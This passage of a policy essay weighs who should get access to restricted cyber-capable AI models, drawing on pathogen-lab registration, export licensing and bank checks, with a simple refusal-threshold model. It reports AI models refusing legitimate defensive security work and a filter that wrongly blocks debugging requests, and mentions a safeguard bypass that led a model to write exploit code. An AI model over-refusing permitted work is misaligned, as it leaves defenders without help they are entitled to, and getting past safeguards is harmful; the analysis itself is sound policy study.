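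Security experts mainly disputed the facts. In an open letter led by Alex Stamos and eventually signed by more than 100 people, they argued that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. They wrote that the bypass only got Fable to review code for security problems, which defenders do every day. Stamos read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones.

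Anthropic later tested this, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable had found in the Amazon report. Amazon had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could try to repeat the test. If the result is right, barring foreigners from Fable because of this bypass prevented almost no harm, since an attacker could have used Kimi instead. The result is less reassuring about Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and greater abilities. It also doesn't rule out a worse, undiscovered bypass, and Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually.

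Others doubted that the government had the legal power to issue the order. BIS had advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying code or technology, isn't an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the law.

### Would individual licences have helped?

The June order used the language of individual licensing but involved no individual review. Lutnick imposed it through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Kessler told the House committee that such a letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications. The decision about every foreigner in the world therefore received less outside review than an ordinary licence application would.

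Case-by-case licensing might have worked for Mythos 5. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organisations, and even if all of them had applied, their applications would have added less than 1% to the number BIS handles in a year. Unlike a rule based on nationality, licensing would have let officials consider ENISA's purpose and security and tell it apart from a front company for Chinese intelligence.

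Ordinary licences would also have been slow. At the 2025 average of 62 days, an organisation that applied on 12 June would have had its answer around 13 August. At the faster 2023 average, it would have had one around 20 July. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, so either answer would have come after the licence was no longer needed. Officials did clear more than 100 organisations in two weeks in June, but they did it through a list that included only American organisations.

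Individual licences were never practical for Fable 5. If a million foreign users had each needed one, BIS would have taken about 33 years to process the applications at its 2025 pace. A single licence for Anthropic covering many users, like GitHub's for Iran, would have avoided this. But Anthropic would then have had to check the users itself, and it couldn't tell which of them were foreign.

Licences would not have repaired the fault in Fable's safeguards either. Anthropic dealt with that by training a new filter, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. Foreign users got their access back, but the new filter mistakenly refuses more harmless coding requests, including debugging, than the old one did, and this affects American and foreign users alike.

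## Does a large institution make a safer applicant? Evidence from pathogen laboratories

Export officials judge each buyer and transaction, but US rules on dangerous pathogens work through institutions, as do the AI tiers that are closed to individuals. A scientist who wants to grow plague bacteria normally has to work at a government-registered laboratory.

In 1995, before these rules existed, Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. Harris had trained in microbiology and had ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations. The supplier told him that it sold only to established laboratories, so he faxed it false information on a forged letterhead and gave his home address (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security*). The supplier shipped the vials. But Harris had phoned to complain about the wait,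 and his description of his planned experiments made the staff suspicious. They alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and the police found the vials unopened in his car.

No law had forbidden the purchase, and Harris pleaded guilty only to wire fraud. A 1996 law required laboratories to register before shipping or receiving select agents, the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. After the 2001 anthrax letters, Congress extended registration to every laboratory that holds select agents and added checks on individuals. Morse, a CDC scientist, helped design the original rules, so his account is well informed but not impartial.

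### How a laboratory gets approval

1. The institution names a responsible official with the authority to make everyone follow the rules. The government recommends choosing someone who doesn't work with the pathogens, but acknowledges in the Federal Register (2002) that some institutions have few staff.
2. The institution applies. It lists its premises, the select agents it wants, the planned work and everyone who will have access, and it writes plans for safety, security and emergencies.
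3. The FBI checks each person's records, a step called a security risk assessment. New applicants send in a form and two fingerprint cards. The FBI also checks private institutions and their owners, but not government agencies as such.
4. Inspectors visit the site. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports and took 19 business days on average to produce each one.
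5. The programme issues a certificate for the listed agents, work and location. The institution typically has to renew it every three years, and each person's clearance also lasts three years.

The FBI vets only the people an institution puts forward. Under the U.S. Code, the institution decides who has "a legitimate need" to handle the agents.

The law doesn't bar people who work alone. The US health department's final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), counts a one-person business as an entity that can register. But that person would need the same plans as a university and would have to pass the same kind of inspection.

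Hospital and diagnostic laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample don't need to have registered beforehand. They must report the finding and then destroy the sample, send it to a registered laboratory, or register. This exemption spares many harmless users from having to register.

### The people the FBI check stops

The law bars a "restricted person" from select agents. It applies this label to anyone who:

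- is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- has a conviction for such a crime
- is a fugitive from justice
- unlawfully uses a controlled drug
- is in the US unlawfully
- has been committed to a mental institution or, in the law's words, "adjudicated as a mental defective"
- is a citizen of a country that the State Department has found to support terrorism repeatedly, such as Iran, and isn't a permanent US resident
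- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces

The government can also refuse people whom police or intelligence agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism, involvement with a violent organisation, or working for a foreign power.

The Federal Select Agent Program rejects very few people. According to its annual report for 2024, it granted 4,210 approvals that year and restricted 18 people, a refusal rate of about 0.4%. Of the 18, seven were in the US unlawfully, six had convictions, three used drugs, one was under indictment and one was restricted on mental health grounds. From 2015 to 2023, the programme restricted between 10 and 30 people a year.

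The approvals include renewals, and some people are counted more than once because they work at several sites. Even if half the approvals were renewals and all 18 restricted people were first-time applicants, the refusal rate for new applicants would be only about 0.8%.

Most of the 18 were probably false rejections by the definition used here, even if the FBI applied the law correctly. A technician with an old fraud conviction or an expired visa is unlikely to be planning an attack. None of the four people who appealed in 2024 succeeded, but an appeal can only correct a factual mistake. Scientists had asked HHS for exemptions for legitimate research, but it replied that the law gave it no power to grant them.

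The FBI restricted nobody for their nationality in 2024, but the rule may still have excluded people. An institution can see from a passport that an Iranian researcher without permanent residency will fail, so it has no reason to submit the name. As with deemed exports, the researcher can lose the job without any recorded refusal. The report also doesn't count people whom institutions chose not to submit for other reasons.

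### Institutions that gave up their pathogens

The programme rarely has to reject an institution either. In 2024 it had 15 applications for new registrations under review. It approved seven, applicants withdrew two, and six were still open at the end of the year. Two of the 15 dated from 2019. The programme approved one after about five years, and the other applicant withdrew. The annual report doesn't explain the delays, and some could have arisen because the institution was still building its laboratory.

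Many more institutions left when the rules first came in. In 2002 at least 1,653 reported holding listed agents. The government expected 817 to register with CDC, as most of the others were exempt or dealt with agricultural diseases. By 2005 only 350 had registered. HHS attributed most of the shortfall to its own overcounting, which had included users of the cosmetic drug Botox, but it also believed that about 200 institutions had destroyed their select agents or transferred them elsewhere rather than register. If so, about 36% of the roughly 550 institutions that had to choose between registering and giving up their agents gave them up.

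HHS thought most of the 200 had left for harmless reasons. Some had finished their research, some universities had moved the work to fewer sites, and some hospitals had used the agents only to test equipment or methods and could switch to other agents. HHS based this view on its experience of the registration process and gave no breakdown. But if 50 of the 200 left because of the burden, and each had five people working with the agents, 250 legitimate users lost access. At its recent rate, the FBI check would take eight to 25 years to stop that many people.

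Morse is unsure how many microbe collections were destroyed because of the rules. Critics have suggested that many were, but the programme tried to find new homes for unwanted collections, and some would have disappeared anyway for lack of money.

Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported a 2002 government estimate that compliance would cost each institution $23,400 to $730,400 in the first year. HHS later estimated long-run costs of $15,300 to $170,000 a year. Small facilities had about five people with access, and some large ones had 100 or more. If the lowest long-run cost belongs to a site with five people and the highest to one with 100, the small site pays about $3,060 per person a year and the large one $1,700. HHS concluded that the rule would cost small institutions no more than 1% of their annual revenue, but the cost may be a much larger share of what a small laboratory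 earns from select agent work if that work brings in only a fraction of its income.

The number of registered institutions has kept falling, from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024. The next table compares the institutions registered with CDC in 2005 and 2024. Only the last column, which covers all 230 institutions, includes those registered with the agriculture department.

| Type of institution | Registered with CDC, 2005 | Registered with CDC, 2024 | Change | People with access per institution, 2024 |
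|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | 105 | 64 | −39% | 43 |
| State and local government | 104 | 65 | −38% | 15 |
| Federal government | 61 | 24 | −61% | 89 |
| Companies | 39 | 30 | −23% | 31 |
| Private nonprofits | 35 | 10 | −71% | 63 |
| Other | 6 | – | – | – |
| All | 350 | 193 | −45% | 40 |

The number of companies fell least, so the rules haven't simply driven out everyone except universities and government. The remaining institutions do seem larger, with an average of about 40 people with access in 2024, up from about 24 in 2005. Fixed costs may have pushed out small users, as they do with small bank accounts. Universities may also have merged laboratories, or the surge in funding after 2001 may have built up large research centres. Institutions that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, which fits any of these explanations.

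Delays also threatened existing users. Weeks before the 12 November 2003 deadline, the American Society for Microbiology asked the government to postpone it because officials hadn't finished vetting researchers and inspecting laboratories, according to The Scientist's *'Select agent' clearances delayed*. The government instead issued provisional approvals so that those still waiting for the FBI could keep working.

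### What happened to the research

In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of whether the 2001 and 2002 laws had harmed research. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, leaving out reviews and other papers that the rules wouldn't affect. Their comparison organism was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia but isn't a select agent. The table gives their results as Morse reports them, with the change in cost calculated from the number of papers.

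| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The rise in the cost of *Klebsiella* papers shows that research was becoming more expensive even without new security rules. After adjusting for that rise, anthrax papers cost about 3.7 times as much as before, and Ebola papers about 1.5 times as much.

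The laws can't account for all of that drop in efficiency. Morse points out that the study didn't consider what kind of research the money paid for. Work on vaccines and drugs, for instance, can require animal experiments in high-containment laboratories, which cost far more than work in a test tube. Funding also jumped after the 2001 attacks, and new grants can take years to produce papers, so measured efficiency would fall for a while after any such jump.

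In other ways the field grew. Scientists published more papers a year on both pathogens, new researchers joined, and more institutions took part. Contrary to what Dias and colleagues had expected, the work didn't concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions. This is evidence against the idea that only the largest institutions could carry on, but the study counted institutions by authors' affiliations, and an author doesn't need to hold the pathogen. A small laboratory that gave up its anthrax could still appear in the data by working with a registered one.

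More of the new researchers also left, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella*. Some may have been graduate students who moved on after their degrees.

American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola but fewer on anthrax. The drop in anthrax papers came in studies that didn't use live, dangerous bacteria, to which the possession rules wouldn't normally apply, so visa delays, export licences or caution might explain it better. Scientists told Dias and colleagues in interviews that their partnerships had continued but sending samples had become slow and tedious, particularly to other countries. In a separate survey in 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate at home or abroad, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades.

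Most researchers don't object to vetting as such. Morse cites a later survey in which 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Respondents rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the system.

### Buying DNA without a known employer

Companies that make DNA to order have to decide whether to trust a buyer, as did the supplier that sold plague bacteria to Harris. They commonly compare the ordered sequence with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. For viruses, the select agent rules cover genetic material that can produce an infectious virus. Shorter sequences of concern fall outside the rules, according to the legal article *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. For those sequences, the company can't rely on a government certificate and has to judge the buyer itself.

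A university virologist can point to a staff page, published papers and a biosafety officer who answers the phone. A member of a community laboratory, where amateurs share equipment, may have none of these. A start-up may not have published anything because it wants to protect an invention. A researcher at a public university in a poorer country may have the right credentials but list them on a website that is out of date or in a language the company's staff can't read.

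Small orders make this worse, as small accounts do at banks. If confirming an unfamiliar buyer takes a specialist an hour and costs $60, that is 1% of a $6,000 order but half of a $120 order.

Carter and Butchello's warning about newer and poorer institutions lacks error rates, which researchers could estimate by placing matched orders. They could order a sequence that triggers a check but is harmless in practice through both a well-known university and a genuine small firm, then compare the responses.

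### Safeguards and insiders

A good institution offers protections that a lone applicant can't easily match. It can lock up the pathogen, keep an inventory and train staff, and colleagues might notice strange behaviour. If something goes wrong, the government knows whom to hold responsible. These protections reduce risk even if the institution's staff are no more honest than anyone else.

According to the Federal Select Agent Program, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers since 2003 and caused no reported illness among the public. In 2024, laboratories reported 224 releases after which staff received medical monitoring or treatment, but none of the releases made anyone ill. They involved 69 people at 41 registered institutions and 876 people at 190 unregistered ones. This comparison favors the registered laboratories because they know what they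 are handling, whereas unregistered ones are often testing a sick patient's sample on an open bench when they discover that it contains a select agent.

Safeguards against accidents don't necessarily stop theft. Laboratories reported no thefts in 2024, and Morse cites a review that found none between 2004 and 2010. But someone with access can take a trace of bacteria and grow more without removing a vial, so the inventory doesn't change. A commenter warned HHS of this when it was writing the rules.

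The 2001 anthrax letters are the hardest case for the view that applicants from large institutions are safer. The letters caused 22 cases of anthrax, five of them fatal. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a long-serving scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins died in 2008 in an apparent suicide, as Discover's *Study* notes, so no court tested the evidence against him. If the FBI was right, the sender worked for the kind of employer that almost any affiliation test would rank highest.

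The present FBI check didn't exist in 2001, and it might not have helped if it had. It looks for things like convictions and unlawful residence, which are unlikely to turn up for someone who has worked for the Army for decades. Registration wouldn't have helped much either, because Fort Detrick had a legitimate need for anthrax.

One attack can't show that government scientists are riskier than other people. They had far more access to anthrax than outsiders did, so an attacker might have come from among them even if they were much more trustworthy. Harris obtained plague bacteria with no institution behind him, and nobody knows what he would have done with them. Two cases are far too few to compare rates of misuse.

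The years since 2003 provide more evidence about people inside the system. If about 10,000 people had access in a typical year, that makes roughly 210,000 person-years by the end of 2024 without a known attack. If the true rate had been higher than about one attack per 70,000 person-years, the chance of seeing at least one would have been at least 95%. Misuse by approved people is therefore very rare, though undetected theft is possible. The record can't show how much of this is due to the checks, because applicants without an institution hardly ever get access.

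Large institutions don't always follow the rules. In testimony to the US Senate, Greenberger listed problems at Fort Detrick involving anthrax and at Texas A&M University involving *Brucella*, which causes a fever in people and animals. Inspectors may find more problems at large institutions because more happens there, so the list doesn't show that smaller ones follow the rules more closely.

The government responded to the anthrax case by watching insiders more closely. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter rules for the most dangerous agents, and officials selected 13 agents for this group. Institutions that hold any of these must assess people before giving them access and keep assessing them afterwards. They must also limit access outside working hours, put three physical barriers around the agents, and train staff every year to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. In 2024, 119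 of the 230 registered institutions held at least one of these agents.

These rules treat a respected employer as insufficient evidence of a person's intentions, which is a sensible lesson from Fort Detrick. Employment is better evidence of the safeguards around that person, but inspectors can check those directly. A five-person company that passes inspection can have locks and records as good as a university's, and the law lets it register on the same terms. Its main disadvantage is having fewer people and less income over which to spread the cost of compliance.

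## Which mistake costs more in AI access

No check separates safe applicants from dangerous ones perfectly, so an AI developer has to decide how much risk to accept. That decision depends on how much harm a wrongly admitted applicant would do and how much good a wrongly rejected one would have done.

### The threshold for refusal

The earlier formula for barring a group also works for a single applicant, if *p* is the chance that this applicant would misuse the access. *B* is again the good that a legitimate user does, but *H* now counts only the harm that a refusal would prevent, so it combines the earlier *s* and *H*. Admitting the applicant brings an expected harm of *pH* and an expected good of (1 − *p*)*B*. The developer should therefore refuse when

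*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Adding *pB* to both sides and dividing by *B* + *H* gives

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If one misuse does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate user does good, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If it does a million times as much, the threshold is about one in a million.

The value of *p* depends on what reviewers have learned about the applicant. In the earlier pool of 10,000, reviewers flag 9 of the 10 malicious applicants and 5% of the others. About 1.8% of the people they flag are malicious, compared with about 0.01% of those who pass.

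| Harm of one misuse | Threshold | Flagged applicants (1.8% risk) | Applicants who pass (0.01% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × *B* | 4.8% | Admit | Admit |
| 100 × *B* | 1.0% | Refuse | Admit |
| 1,000,000 × *B* | 0.0001% | Refuse | Refuse |

For these reviewers, vetting is the best policy only if the harm from one misuse is between about 56 and 9,500 times the benefit from one legitimate user. Below that range, the developer should admit even the people its reviewers flag. Above it, the developer should withhold the model from everyone, including people who pass. More accurate reviewers would widen the range at both ends.

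Monitoring raises the threshold because it lowers *H*. Suppose an attack takes ten weeks and does equal harm in each, but the developer notices after two weeks and revokes the attacker's access. The harm falls from 100 × *B* to 20 × *B*, and the flagged applicants in the second row are now worth admitting. The same monitoring would cut the harm in the last row to 200,000 × *B*, which is still far too high to admit anyone. Monitoring also helps little when a single answer is enough to cause the damage, because the attacker keeps that answer after losing access.

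Monitoring can also lower *B* if it drives away people with confidential work or interrupts harmless tasks. Before releasing GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

### What a wrongly admitted attacker gains

The strict view of vetting needs *H* to be large even after subtracting what a rejected attacker could do with a public model.

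By autumn 2026, public models already had advanced cyber capabilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM‑5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can build a complete working attack on a software flaw without human help, as can Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. Simple tricks got past GLM‑5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with safeguards.

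Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the research group Epoch AI also found GLM‑5.3 dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published fixes for some flaws but hadn't yet delivered them to users. GLM‑5.3 worked out the flaws from the fixes and wrote attacks that used them, for about $1,000 of computing per version.

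Some attackers already use open-source AI. In August 2026, researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't have prevented that attack by rejecting an applicant.

The newest restricted models would still add to what an attacker can do. OpenAI classed Astra as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The company said Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In testing, it found two such flaws and combined them into one attack.

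The case for strict vetting is therefore much stronger for a model like Astra than for one released half a year earlier. A developer that keeps rejecting applicants for an older model under its launch rules may be preventing very little harm.

Reports of misuse don't show how common malicious applicants are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI companies' security analyses indicate that malicious actors and groups associated with states use AI in cyber operations. But to estimate *p*, a developer would need to know what share of its own applicants are such actors.

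### What a wrongly rejected defender loses

The best evidence on *B* comes from organisations that were given access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software during the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have put more staff on the work the second time, so the model may not explain the whole increase.

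Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and by 22 May had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) called the low number of fixes "weird" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic explained that many reports were recent, that it might have missed some fixes, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

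If maintainers can't repair flaws as fast as models find them, rejected defenders lose less than the number of flaws found suggests. Someone who can repair ten flaws a month gains little from a model that finds a hundred instead of fifty. Generally available models also do much of this work. Anthropic's business customers used one of them, Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. According to Schneier on Security, the Czech company Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model with better software around it to reproduce Mythos's results in finding flaws.

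Rejected defenders lose more when they need to prove that a flaw is dangerous than when they need to find one. In August, OpenAI compared GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, with the general GPT‑5.6 Sol. The specialised model did better on one test of finding flaws and worse on another, which OpenAI attributed partly to shorter reports. But it was far less likely to refuse requests for the test attacks that penetration testers need. A tester without Red access can still find many flaws but may be unable to show a client which ones are dangerous.

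A rejected applicant also keeps getting the ordinary model's refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate defensive work. They tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, so each refusal was a mistake.

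| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Strengthening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Checking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

These percentages count requests, not applicants, and the models are too old for the results to describe today's products.

In the study, models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers resubmitted the refused requests without the claims of authorisation, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. An honest applicant who fails vetting therefore can't make up for it by explaining themselves to the ordinary model.

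### Hospitals, small firms and poorer countries

The benefit of giving a defender access also depends on how many people rely on the defender's work and how well protected they already are. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may protect millions of people. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on such projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the year's new code. Suppose one misuse does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary user does good, and a maintainer does 50 times as much good as an ordinary user. The threshold then rises from 1% for the ordinary user to 33% for the maintainer. An affiliation test may reject this maintainer, because a volunteer often has no employer connected with the project.

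*Asymmetry by Design* treats critical organisations with weak security as a separate group, and many hospitals presumably belong in it. Anthropic has begun to admit such organisations. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of the company's announcement, reports about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, in sectors including healthcare, power and water.

Many hospitals will benefit without getting access themselves, because they run software that admitted companies repair. But they are protected only once they install the repairs. As the Firefox experiment shows, attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. A hospital that takes months to update could be in more danger for a while as admitted companies publish more fixes. Access to a powerful model wouldn't help such a hospital much unless it also had people to install the updates.

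Poorer countries may be losing more, though the evidence is thin. In June 2026, OpenAI listed government partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, and described a growing partnership with the UK. All are rich. The list doesn't show that OpenAI rejected anyone else, and poorer governments may not have asked. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so vetting is only one barrier there. None of these sources includes an estimate of how many attacks hospitals, small firms or poorer countries suffer because a developer turned them away.

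### Turning to open-weight models

Some defenders who can't get help from a restricted model use a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face did during the July 2026 break-in. Hugging Face switched because a model refused its requests, not because a developer rejected its application, but a rejected applicant can make the same switch. Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue later argued that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, "not just a few selected ones", as Soni and Singh reported for Reuters. Z.ai made a similar case when it launched GLM‑5.3, saying that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters.

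After a switch like this, the developer can no longer see what the user is doing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that nobody can monitor a model running on private systems. An attacker who switches no longer has to fear that the developer will notice and cut off access.

A rejected user who turns to an open-weight model also gets one that is months behind the best closed models. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the gap for Epoch AI on 16 October, using an index of capability that combines several cybersecurity tests. GLM‑5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, which put it between OpenAI's GPT‑5.4 from March (157) and GPT‑5.5 from April (162), and a little behind Mythos Preview (165). The best closed models in October scored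 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

Two governments had found a similar gap for an earlier model, GLM‑5.2, released in June. AISI found it four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it about as capable in cybersecurity as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Epoch AI used different tests, so its slightly larger estimate in October doesn't mean the gap has started to widen.

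AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. A longer gap strengthens the case for refusal because it lowers the threshold. Suppose a malicious user of the restricted model does extra harm worth 10 × *B* every month until an open-weight model catches up. If that takes two years, refusing the user prevents harm worth 240 × *B*, and the threshold is about 0.4%. If it takes six months, refusal prevents only 60 × *B*, and the threshold rises to 1.6%.

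This assumes that *B* stays the same, which is reasonable if defenders mainly use the access to repair flaws. A repair made in April still protects people in October, after attackers have caught up. If defenders need the model for daily work, such as investigating break-ins, they too can switch to an open-weight model once one is good enough. A shorter gap then reduces both *B* and *H*, and the threshold doesn't change if they fall by the same proportion.

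Who may use restricted models still matters, even though open-weight models are not far behind. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) treats that short gap as a reason to stop arguing about access. But Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in one month, so a six-month lead can help defenders a great deal if they are approved before it ends. With so little time, a developer that plans to admit hospitals and small firms eventually has good reason to do so early.

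Nobody has published a count of rejected applicants who move to open-weight models. If nearly all attackers switch but company policy keeps most defenders from doing so, refusal mainly hurts defenders. If attackers find the open models harder to use than Epoch AI's researchers did, refusal prevents more harm than the index suggests.

### Why biology is different

SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates models, found GLM‑5.2 only a few months behind leading American models on both biology and cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks in the test, so virologists and terrorists who are denied access to a vetted model both have a substitute.

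But much less is known about what a model adds to a real biological attack. Researchers could measure this directly by giving some volunteers a model and comparing their work with that of volunteers without one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) instead uses automated tests as a proxy, and recommends them for deciding when a fuller evaluation is needed. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because their own testing couldn't rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. Such a result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't give a value for *H*.

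| Quantity | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, the chance of misuse | Guessed | Guessed |
| *H*, the harm a refusal prevents | Guessed, though tests show what models can attack | Guessed from proxy tests |
| *B*, the good a legitimate user does | Partly measured as flaws found and fixed | Guessed |
| Lag of open-weight models | Measured at 4 to 7 months | "A few months" in one evaluation |
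| Share of misuse that monitoring stops | Guessed | Guessed |

The measured part of *B* is itself incomplete, because a count of repaired flaws doesn't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented. In biology, even the fall in research output after the pathogen laws of 2001 and 2002 is only a rough measure of the losses that restrictions cause.

Guesses about *H* matter more in biology than in cybersecurity because the worst cases are much worse. In the earlier example, one misuse does a million times as much harm as a legitimate user does good. If 99 of every 100 attackers could do the same damage with an open-weight model, refusal would prevent only 1% of that harm, or 10,000 × *B*. That is still just above about 9,500 × *B*, the level below which reviewers should start admitting people who pass. So even if nearly all attackers could use another model, a developer could reasonably withhold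 the most dangerous capabilities from all but the most thoroughly checked applicants. In cybersecurity, if one misuse did 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate user does good, the same substitution would cut the preventable harm to 10 × *B*, and the developer should admit everyone.

Few biology requests come close to the worst case. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) separates abilities that people often group together, such as predicting a protein's shape, designing a new protein and constructing a living organism. It recommends focusing evaluations on those that could lead to large-scale harm. A developer that follows this advice could use the cautious threshold for help with making a virus more dangerous and a much more lenient one for predicting protein shapes. If it applies the cautious threshold to all of biology, most of the people it rejects will have asked for something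 that was never very dangerous.

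## What the older regimes imply for AI access

AI developers share something with each of the older gatekeepers. The table compares them by who decides, what consequences the decision-maker faces for each kind of mistake, how many people apply, and how much control remains after approval.

| System | Who decides | Yearly volume | Cost of a false acceptance to the decision-maker | Cost of a false rejection to the decision-maker | Control after approval |
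|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Each bank | Millions of accounts | Fines | Lost fees | Can watch payments and close the account |
| Security checks on foreign scientists | Government officials | About 30,000 UK decisions in 2025 | Public blame | Almost nothing | Can cancel a visa but can't take back knowledge |
| Export licensing | Officials from several departments | About 30,500 US applications in 2025 | Public blame | Almost nothing | Can inspect some buyers but rarely recover goods |
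| Pathogen laboratories | Two US agencies and the FBI | About 4,200 approvals of people in 2024 | Public blame | Almost nothing | Can inspect and withdraw registration |
| AI developers | Each developer, sometimes with the government | Unpublished | Lawsuits and lost reputation | Lost fees | Can watch requests and end access at once |

Developers' incentives are closest to those of banks, which lose only the fees when they reject an honest customer, while officials who reject an honest applicant don't lose any fees.

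A rejected bank customer can usually try many other banks, but a researcher who needs one of the best models has only a few developers to ask. Those developers may also rely on the same verification company. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* names Persona as its verification partner, and OpenAI has used Persona too, so someone whose document Persona can't read could be shut out of both programmes. Developers can still reach different decisions about the same person. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one user wrote that Anthropic had approved them instantly, while OpenAI kept refusing them after Persona had accepted their ID.

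Developers have much more control after approval than the other gatekeepers. A developer that stores requests can examine all of them and end a user's access within minutes. It can therefore approve more applicants it is unsure about, except where a single answer could cause the harm. Developers lose this control once people can download the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis in which 61.5% of the biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

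The best comparison also depends on the tier. Anthropic limits Red Team access to 75 people per organisation and Specialized access to 25, so it can review applicants one by one, much as US regulators do for people who work in pathogen laboratories. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 8,902 people held active clearances for that work in 2024. The lower cybersecurity tiers are open to individuals and cost each user little, so a developer has the same reason as a bank to turn away anyone who takes long to check.

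### Did customer checks succeed in finance?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends know-your-customer (KYC) checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power. It calls this a natural extension of the checks' "success in finance", but gives no measure of that success. To show that regulators enforce the rules, it cites the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for systemic failures in its customer checks. The fine also shows how badly a large bank's checks can fail.

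In the research on banks, customer checks seem to help investigators, but nobody has shown that they reduce the crimes behind the money. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny found that detection and enforcement rose by 31% after a country's evaluation, but found no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud. In the e-mail experiment by Findley and colleagues, about a third of the banks' replies that asked for identity documents would have let a criminal send a stand-in's passport. Many small, honest customers have also lost their accounts because of these checks.

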